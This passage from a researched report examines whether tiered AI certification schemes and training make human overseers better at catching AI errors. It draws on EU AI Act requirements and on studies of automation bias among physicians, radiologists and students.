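# Do tiered staff certification schemes produce competent human oversight of AI?

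## What are tiered certification schemes, and what must an AI overseer be able to do?

A tiered certification scheme is a set of credentials ranked by level. Each level has its own requirements, and some give holders powers that lower levels don't. A well-known example outside AI is Six Sigma, a quality control method whose practitioners progress through coloured belts to black. Employers, software companies and governments now rank people's AI skills similarly, using belts, badges and grades.

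Lawmakers rely on people to catch AI systems' mistakes. Human oversight means watching an AI system's work to detect errors or harm, and stepping in when needed. An overseer is the person an organisation assigns to do this, such as a radiologist who checks an AI reading of a head scan or a bank employee who reviews automated refusals of credit. European Union law will soon require employers to choose overseers who are competent and trained, and a ranked credential looks like a convenient way to show that they have done so. Its effect on people's ability to find errors depends on what they had to do to earn it and whether it grades the skill that oversight requires.

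### Certificates, certifications and licences

A training certificate records that someone completed a course, with or without a test at the end. A certification states that an assessing body found that a person met a set standard. It usually expires unless the holder renews it through a new test, further education or proof of practice. A licence is a certification that the law requires people to hold to do the work, as it does for surgeons and airline pilots. The EU's AI Act doesn't create a licence for overseers, although an overseer may well hold one for the underlying job, as a radiologist does.

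ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for certifying people. Its 2026 edition, whose title ANSI (the American National Standards Institute) gives as "General Requirements For Bodies Operating Certification Of Persons", sets requirements for certification bodies in any occupation, but does not specify what an AI overseer should know. ANSI also quotes Carl Bowman, who runs examinations at the certification company CompTIA, as saying that certification "has always been designed to measure competence for a job". The choice of job therefore matters, because an examination based on the job of using a chatbot measures competence at using a chatbot, however well the certification body runs it.

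The standard's previous edition, from 2012, also treated training and certifying people within the same legal entity as a threat to impartiality. Several AI schemes combine the two roles.

### What a level rests on in current AI schemes

Rydoo, which makes software for expense claims, uses a tiered scheme that relies almost entirely on self-report. Arias and Klein (2026), who both work there, describe it in *The AI Guild*, and Klein built the assessment. Rydoo invited 255 employees to place themselves on a scale of judo belts, and 208 did. Fifteen were white belts, 68 yellow and 76 green, which leaves 49 for blue, brown and black together. Employees read scenarios about how they would behave with AI and picked the closest match. The higher belts also required a written explanation. The employee, not a manager, decides when to try for the next level.

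Arias and Klein concede that someone could skew the result. They think it would not be worth the trouble, because colleagues expect a brown or black belt to produce complex workflows and tools that a novice could not fake. This argument is reasonable for the highest belts, though Klein doubts that Rydoo has a confirmed black belt yet. It is much weaker for the yellow and green belts, who make up 144 of the 208. Klein also asks how a green belt writing the assessment would define a brown belt.

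The belts grade how staff use AI. A white belt in finance treats it as a convenience, while a brown or black belt uses it to improve the whole finance function and teaches others. Arias comes closest to describing oversight in remarking that a black belt can judge whether a tool should exist. Klein worries that some of the prompts and skills staff share may be out of date or wrong, but no belt, as described, requires anyone to find such errors.

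In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, Simo (2025) announced that OpenAI planned to certify people at different levels of "AI fluency", from the basics up to prompt engineering, with a target of 10 million Americans by 2030. Learners would prepare for the credential and obtain it inside ChatGPT. In *Testimony of Chaya Nayak*, given to a US House committee in January, Nayak (2026) described the scheme's two steps. Participants first earn a "course certification" by completing AI Foundations, a course in which they practise tasks and receive feedback inside ChatGPT. They then earn the full OpenAI Certification through more coursework and a hands-on project.

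In the terms above, the lower credential is a training certificate, since completing the course earns it and Nayak mentions no separate examination. The upper one also requires a project, which is better evidence, though Nayak does not explain who marks it or against what standard. Both credentials concern using AI. Nayak describes the full certification as proof that a person can apply AI "effectively and responsibly" at work, which may include checking outputs, but completing a project with AI differs from reviewing several hundred outputs to find the few that are wrong.

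China's state scheme has the most demanding assessment of the group. The national standard for AI engineering staff, *人工智能工程技术人员国家职业技术技能标准* (China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, 2021), sets out junior, intermediate and senior grades. Candidates need 64 hours of training for the junior grade and 80 for each of the others, and they must also meet education and experience requirements. For example, a graduate with a bachelor's degree who holds the junior grade must work in the occupation for three years before applying for the intermediate grade, and for four more before applying for the senior grade.

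Candidates then take two examinations and must score 60 out of 100 in both. The theory paper lasts at least 90 minutes. The practical test lasts at least two hours, and candidates carry out design tasks or simulated operations in front of at least three assessors. A Chinese grade therefore rests on attendance, a written test and work that assessors observe in a test room, not on the job. But the occupation is engineering, and its five tracks cover chips, platforms, language and speech, computer vision, and application integration. Some of the skills overlap with oversight. For example, an intermediate engineer in language and speech must be able to assess by hand how accurate a system's results are. The engineer does this to improve the product, whereas an overseer has to decide whether to let a particular output stand.

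ISACA, an association that trains and certifies auditors and security specialists, offers credentials closer to the subject of oversight. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reported in October that ISACA was taking applications for a trial version of an AI governance certification and planned the full launch for early 2027. It will join separate ISACA credentials in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk, which are divided more by profession than by rank and so are only loosely tiered. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA described the new credential as an umbrella over those professions, meant to help people control and govern AI. Maundrill does not report how ISACA will assess candidates, so it is unclear whether the governance credential will require more than a written test.

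Governing AI is also different from checking its output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, separates oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer follows the system's behaviour over many cases and may retrain it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces rules and contracts. A governance credential could plausibly prepare someone for systemic and compliance oversight, but it would not by itself teach them to recognise a bleed that the software missed.

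One published tiered scheme has a level for overseers, though it is a proposal that no one uses yet. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, sorts staff by what they do with AI rather than by seniority. Everyone in the organisation belongs to level L0 and needs only a record of awareness training. People whose jobs require AI belong to L1 and need training on the particular systems they use. Those who operate or oversee high-risk systems belong to L2. They must be able to recognise malfunction and drift and detect bias, and they must know when and how to override the system. They also need a documented assessment of competence, which the employer reviews at least once a year or whenever the system changes.

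Interface nevertheless advises against creating a certification for AI literacy until there is a validated way to measure it, and warns that an early certification could become a box-ticking exercise. The brief cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the existing validated scales were for students and the general public. The advice seems sound, though it counts against the schemes already on the market. Among these tiered schemes, the strictest exam is for engineers, and the scheme that includes a level for overseers has no validated test.

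### What EU law requires of overseers and their employers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them in their work. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are, or form part of, a product already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026.

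Article 4 applies to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk, and concerns "AI literacy", the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way. The original version required organisations to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The amended version requires them to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, taking into account people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom they will use the system. A new sentence adds that organisations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". In the recitals, the European Union explains that it made the change because the original duty burdened smaller firms and because a single strict duty did not suit every type of organisation.

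The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement started only on 2 August 2026. The softer wording had taken effect six days earlier, so authorities had no power to enforce the stricter wording while it was in force.

Article 14 concerns high-risk systems and falls mainly on the provider, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The consolidated wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do:

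- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

In its non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, sorts these abilities into understanding the system and being aware of one's autonomy over it. It places awareness of over-reliance under autonomy, along with the power to override and stop the system. That grouping makes sense because an employee who defers to the system out of habit has given up some of the authority the employer granted.

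When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another biometric trait, Article 14 also requires at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to confirm the identification separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers may lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Under Article 26(2), the employer, as deployer, must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Omnibus did not change this wording. It lists competence and training separately, so a course record alone would not seem to satisfy it. It prescribes no certificate, examination or detection rate, and it does not define "necessary". The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines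 on Article 26, which may supply some of these details.

No employer has to comply with Article 14 or 26 yet. The Omnibus moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The stated reasons were delays to technical standards and national authorities.

Even then, there will be gaps in coverage. If a provider put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's duties apply to its operators only after a significant change in design, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must add requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. The recital that lists what to carry over includes the design rules, among them Article 14,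 but omits Article 26, so the duty to choose a competent overseer may not apply to AI in machinery.

### Missed errors and false alarms

The over-reliance that Article 14 describes is called automation bias. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when the output is wrong. An invented example with round numbers shows how this bias differs from a lack of knowledge and why judging an overseer requires two rates.

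A housing office uses an AI system to draft decisions on applications for aid. Of 1,000 drafts, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. An officer reviews them all and rejects 20 of the wrong drafts and 19 of the right ones. Her detection rate, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs she rejects, is 19 out of 950, or 2%.

Suppose the same officer would have decided 35 of those 50 difficult files correctly without a draft. With the draft, she caught only 20 of the errors. The difference of 15 is automation bias, meaning errors she knew enough to spot but let through because she trusted the machine. She would have got the other 15 files wrong either way. Lessons in housing law might help with those 15, but not with the errors caused by automation bias.

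If each rejection reverses the draft, the office makes 951 correct decisions, compared with 950 if it had accepted every draft. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, in which the overseer identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them, from the more demanding goal of synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either alone. The officer detects some errors but achieves almost no synergy.

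Suppose she then takes a course that forcefully warns her never to trust the machine. Afterwards, she rejects 40 of 50 wrong drafts and 190 of 950 right ones. Her detection rate has doubled to 80%, which a course provider could truthfully advertise, but her false alarm rate has risen from 2% to 20% and the office's right decisions have fallen to 800.

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies such judgements, distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and her general readiness to reject outputs. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Her d′ is −0.25 + 2.05, or 1.80, before the course and 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, afterwards. She now rejects outputs more often but is slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

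More suspicion can still be the right policy. Missing a haemorrhage is far worse than taking a second look at a healthy scan, and in most offices a rejection leads to a second look, not an automatic reversal. The right balance depends on how bad each error is. But a detection rate without a false alarm rate is not enough to show that a scheme improved anybody's judgement. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and sets no figure for either rate.

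### What a certificate can and cannot change

An overseer with excellent judgement may still be ineffective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues build on this work, writing that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to carry it out.

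Access to information is the condition that a credential can affect most directly. A course can teach how a system works, where it tends to fail and what its confidence scores mean, and an examination can check that the candidate learned it. But the housing officer also needs the applicant's file, the system's logs and some indication of how the draft came about, which the provider and the employer supply. General knowledge about AI also may not carry over to the system she uses, which is presumably why Interface would have employers review an overseer's competence whenever that system changes.

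An overseer's causal power comes from the employer and the design of the system. A credential affects that power only if the organisation links them, for instance by letting staff above a certain level suspend a system without asking a manager. None of the four schemes from Rydoo, OpenAI, China and ISACA gives its holders this kind of power. Interface's L2 comes closer because it pairs the assessment with a formal oversight assignment.

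Self-control here means the overseer's ability to act on her own judgement. She needs it to check the four-hundredth file as carefully as the fourth, and to reject a draft even when a queue is building up. Training may teach some useful habits, but fatigue, workload and interruptions probably matter more. An assessor who watches a rested candidate for two hours will learn little about the effects of these pressures.

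Intentions are even harder to certify. The overseer must aim to reduce the risks, though she might prefer to clear the backlog or avoid trouble with her manager. A certifying body can require certificate holders to accept a code of conduct, and the Chinese standard includes one that calls for objectivity and obeying the law. But an employer can quickly undermine such a code by paying staff according to the number of files they close.

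Article 26(2) addresses some of the same conditions. The competence and training it requires relate to access to information, and the authority it requires relates to power. The support it requires can be read to include time, tools and backing from management, on which self-control partly depends. Nothing in the article's wording corresponds to fitting intentions.

### Four ways in which a credential might matter

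A credential can make a difference by teaching the officer to tell right drafts from wrong ones more reliably. OpenAI's scheme openly relies on this teaching, although Simo admits that retraining programmes have "a mixed record". If the credential works by teaching, the same officer should score better after the course than before it, on a measure that includes her false alarms.

A certification scheme can also select for ability and diligence. Able and diligent people may be more likely to seek a credential and pass the test, in which case an employer who hires or assigns staff by credential gets better overseers even if the course taught them nothing. Economists call it signalling when someone uses a credential to show a quality they already had. China's standard selects heavily before the exam by requiring degrees and years of practice. Selection helps employers who can choose among candidates,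 but it does little for those who must put their existing staff through the scheme, and it weakens when nearly everyone holds the credential.

A third route is authority. The officer knows no more than before, but her level now entitles her to stop the system, and colleagues accept it when she does. Her detection rate in a laboratory would stay the same, but harm to applicants could still fall because she can stop errors that someone else would previously have signed off. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a test of detection alone would miss this benefit.

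Finally, a credential documents compliance by letting the employer show an inspector, a client or a court that it took measures, whether or not oversight improved as a result. Such records are useful in themselves under the amended Article 4, which requires measures but no particular level of AI literacy. Interface rightly notes that a completion record shows only that training took place, and that evidence of better understanding requires an assessment.

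The routes can operate together, so their effects are easy to misread. Suppose certified officers at the housing office catch 60% of wrong drafts and the others catch 40%, at equal false alarm rates. The course may have taught the certified officers to check more carefully. But the careful officers could equally have signed up first, or the office could have given certified staff more time per file. Assigning places on the course at random and giving everyone the same time per file would separate these explanations.

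## Do trained and experienced people catch more AI errors?

Experience makes people harder to mislead, and some kinds of training lead them to check AI output more carefully, but neither comes close to removing automation bias. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training and radiologists with years of practice both did much worse when an AI system gave them wrong advice. Few researchers have randomly assigned people to receive training, and their participants were mostly students rather than working overseers.

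### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the closest test of trained professionals, which took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. It covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

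Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The trial's public registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the marking scheme. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

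Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained a planted error. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, the loss on those three cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

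Every participant in the trial had taken the course, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The trial therefore does not show that the course failed, since untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. On training, it shows only that physicians still had a large weakness after 20 hours of it.

The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference combines two effects. Some physicians presumably gave up a diagnosis they would have reached alone, which is automation bias. Others would have got the case wrong anyway and only lacked the correct advice that helped their colleagues. The paper attributes the whole difference to automation bias, which is more than the trial's design can support.

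An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests that the missing help was substantial. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly gave some of 60 AI-trained physicians access to a language model. Of the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, and both groups took about ten minutes per case. If the cases in the two trials were similarly hard, even the physicians who received planted errors did far better than they would have alone. This comparison is rough because the participants differed and the cases may have too.

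The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so trained physicians also left good advice unused. Both groups had received the training and differed only in their access to the model, yet the paper treats its result as support for AI education.

The physicians in Pakistan gained much more from AI than those in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which did not test training. According to Sánchez, the 50 physicians in that trial had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Training may be one reason for the difference, but the physicians in Pakistan also started from 42.6%, which left far more room for a model to help.

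### Trials that assign the training

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

Students adopted the AI's wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the lesson did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the lesson also made students more likely to reject correct recommendations.

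Urging people to be suspicious also seems to backfire. Peters and Scharlau asked participants to classify images with help from an AI system, and deliberately made its advice worse as the experiment went on. The German research centre TRR 318 reports in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* that a call for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

Practising the checks may work better than reading about them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned why language models produce incomplete or wrong answers. Then, on topics unrelated to the later test, they practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and deciding whether to ask again.

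Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did pupils who had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the six left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers did not tell the pupils this.

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

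The school timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended, so the workshop classes may have been stronger in science to begin with. In addition, 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. For the suggested prompts, Clerc and colleagues calculated a d′ of 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.15). The workshop pupils clearly acted on their doubts more often, but it is less certain that they had become better at recognising a deficient prompt.

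A larger trial, which ended in August 2026, could answer some of these questions. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational institutions in Chongqing, China. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to work with or without generative AI, and with or without training in a step-by-step procedure for evaluating advice. The training took four weekly 45-minute sessions. Teachers gradually withdrew their support, so the trial can test whether students keep using the procedure without reminders, as an overseer would have to.

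### Experiencing failures during training

Older research on industrial automation tested a more demanding kind of training, in which trainees see the machine fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but they also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

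All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half then trained with an aid that worked perfectly. The other half trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed the misses.

In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. The missed fault was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only received the warning, compared with two of the eleven (18.2%) who had experienced failures in training. The groups were tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

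When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22.2% of the warned students and again 18.2% of the others overlooked it, so the gap had almost closed. The warned students had learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from the special training, but only after a fault had been missed.

The special training did not help against a different kind of error. At the end of the session, the aid detected a real fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of students ordered the wrong repair, split almost equally between the two groups. A fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

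Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed them. The housing officer is therefore likely to benefit more from practice on drafts containing her own system's errors than from a general course on AI's weaknesses. Some drafts should omit a problem the system ought to have raised, because an officer who has only seen false statements may not think to look for omissions.

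Even then, she would miss some errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In the spacecraft experiment, experience of failures greatly reduced one type of error, which fits that conclusion if "prevented" means removed entirely.

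### Does expertise protect people?

Sánchez reports the clearest figures on experience, from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had simulated the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

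When the AI's suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Experience therefore made a large difference, but mostly for the very experienced group, which still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

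Sánchez cautions that the simulated system erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. An AI system can also improve results overall even if its mistakes mislead the people who check it. The same review covers a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI support raised the share of cancers detected by screening from 73.8% to 80.5% without increasing false positives.

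A smaller British study isolates automation bias better, because the same ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers were skilled enough to find most of these cancers on their own, but often missed them when the AI flagged nothing.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for oversight failures, cites a similar experiment in which Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. More than half of the errors therefore had other causes, such as a lack of skill in reading knee scans, which a course on AI would not address.

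Knowing that a system is unreliable does not always stop experts from following its wrong advice either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians did about equally badly whether they thought the same wrong advice came from an AI system or from a human expert. If people tend to defer to any confident advice, lessons about AI may miss part of the problem.

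Professionals can also err by rejecting too much of an AI's advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 crowdworkers recruited from the public online. Both groups took a short training module and then judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. An AI system suggested answers, which the researchers set to be right on 16 of every 20 items.

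Chen and colleagues report that on items the AI got wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66.0% of the time and crowdworkers 74.4%. These averages include a round in which participants saw no AI advice. Excluding that round raises the rates to about 70% and 80%, which means tutors caught about 30% of the AI's errors and crowdworkers about 20%. The published accuracy figures can also be used to calculate how often each group rejected correct advice.

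| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 18% | 11% |
| d′ (approximate) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The tutors caught more errors because they rejected more advice overall. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, and because the AI was usually right, rejecting more of its advice made them less accurate. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, describes a similar tendency in medicine, where highly trained experts are the most likely to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are.

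The tutors' training had not made them better at the task, since without AI they scored no higher than the crowdworkers. Their average age was 22, so they may have had little experience. But an employer who chose overseers by professional background would have picked the less accurate group.

These studies compare people with different levels of experience, or professionals with the public. None compares staff at different tiers of one AI certification scheme, so there is still no evidence that, for example, a brown belt at Rydoo catches more AI errors than a green belt.

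### AI literacy and overconfidence

Rydoo's self-assigned belts depend on people being able to judge their own ability, and using AI seems to make this harder. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in American law school admission tests. In the smaller experiment, participants with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their own performance by about 4 points.

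The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most when working without AI, but this pattern largely disappeared when participants used it. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* (Neuroscience News) reports that the participants who knew most about AI overestimated themselves more than the others did. This is a correlation, so it does not show that learning about AI causes overconfidence, but it raises doubts about a scheme that treats AI literacy as a sign of good judgement.

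In the French school study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their final scores (r = 0.01) and did not reliably predict how they handled prompts. Only what they did during the task was informative. The questionnaire asked about attitudes and trust as well as knowledge, and nobody had validated it for that age group, so the study does not directly test self-assigned belts.

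Confidence in a single answer is not much more useful. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and their confidence did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who double-checks only the cases she feels unsure about could therefore miss many important errors.

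### Skill loss after regular use

An overseer must be able to judge a case without the AI, and regular use of the AI may weaken that ability. Sánchez found only one direct study of this in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

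The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The researchers did not assign AI use at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, which seems right for one before-and-after study. It is still worrying because these were experienced specialists and their detection rate fell within months.

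A similar decline appeared in an experiment on misinformation. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged items with and without a chatbot over four weeks. They did much better with the chatbot's help, but their accuracy when judging alone declined. From each measurement to the next, it fell by 3.5 percentage points when tested before they used the chatbot in a session, and by 7.7 points when tested straight after. The paper suggests that short-term dependence or tiredness, rather than lost skill, explains part of the steeper fall.

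A tool's design can limit the loss of skill. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 school students. Compared with the control group, students who practised with a standard GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse when they later worked without it. A version that made students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers greatly reduced this loss. The students were still learning their skill, whereas the Polish doctors already had theirs, so the two studies may not show the same process.

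If skills do fade, an exam that an overseer passed before her employer introduced the system is weak evidence of how well she can check it a year later.

### Workload, interface and authority

The same person can catch most errors under some conditions and few under others. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe an experiment in which Parasuraman and colleagues put non-pilots in a flight simulator. When participants monitored the engines by hand, they detected over 70% of faults. When automation monitored the engines while participants steered and managed fuel, they detected a much smaller share of the faults it missed. Participants who only had to supervise the automation showed no such decline.

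The participants had the skill to notice the faults, but missed them mainly because other work took their attention. A housing officer who answers the phone while she reviews drafts is in the same position. Attention also tends to drift when faults are rare, even without competing work.

Shortage of time affects how people approach checking AI output. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check each one individually, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

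Workshop participants asked for a clearer description of their responsibilities, more insight into how the AI reached its grades, a way to contribute meaningfully to the work, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues turned these requests into twelve recommendations for designing oversight software. The workshops explored people's experiences and did not test whether following the recommendations helps overseers catch more errors.

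There is better evidence that the information on the screen matters. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light summarising three other language models' ratings of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

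Both groups had AI training, so this gain came on top of any benefit from the training. But the traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. It would help less with errors that all the models make, and a false green light could increase automation bias.

The order in which people see information matters too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. An employer could ask overseers to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's suggestion, at least for a sample of cases, though this would use some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

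Longer explanations from the AI may not help people catch its errors. In the tutoring experiment, written explanations made participants more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. Participants also took roughly 10 to 12 seconds per item with explanations, compared with 6 or 7 with only the AI's answer, and were not significantly more accurate.

Motivation has a limited effect as well. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, from The Next Web, describes an experiment with a model chosen because it was usually wrong on the questions asked. Participants who could consult it answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. Paying those with AI for accuracy raised their score only to 16%. Bonuses for careful checking would therefore probably help a little, but they would not make up for a misleading tool.

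In all of these experiments, participants could reject the AI's advice without asking a manager or delaying a queue of applicants. The results may therefore overstate the performance of trained people in offices where every rejection means extra work or an argument.

Bauer also sees authority as a weak point in the law. He notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. But a regulator can mostly observe only whether the employer assigned and trained a reviewer, which Bauer calls "a poor proxy" for the ability to override. He runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the experiments with trained physicians support him on this point.

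Faas and colleagues accept the case for human oversight and argue that employers and designers must create the conditions it needs to work. The physician trials give this argument some support, since a change to the screen improved the scores of people who already had training. An employer choosing between a general AI course and better conditions for review, such as giving reviewers uninterrupted time and having them record a decision before they see the AI's answer, should probably start with the conditions.

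## What did Six Sigma belts change?

Productivity per employee grew more at companies that adopted Six Sigma than at similar companies, but nobody has shown that earning a belt makes a person better at the work. Within companies, experience leading earlier projects predicts success. Some belts require that experience, while others require only a short multiple-choice test.

### A method with ranked roles

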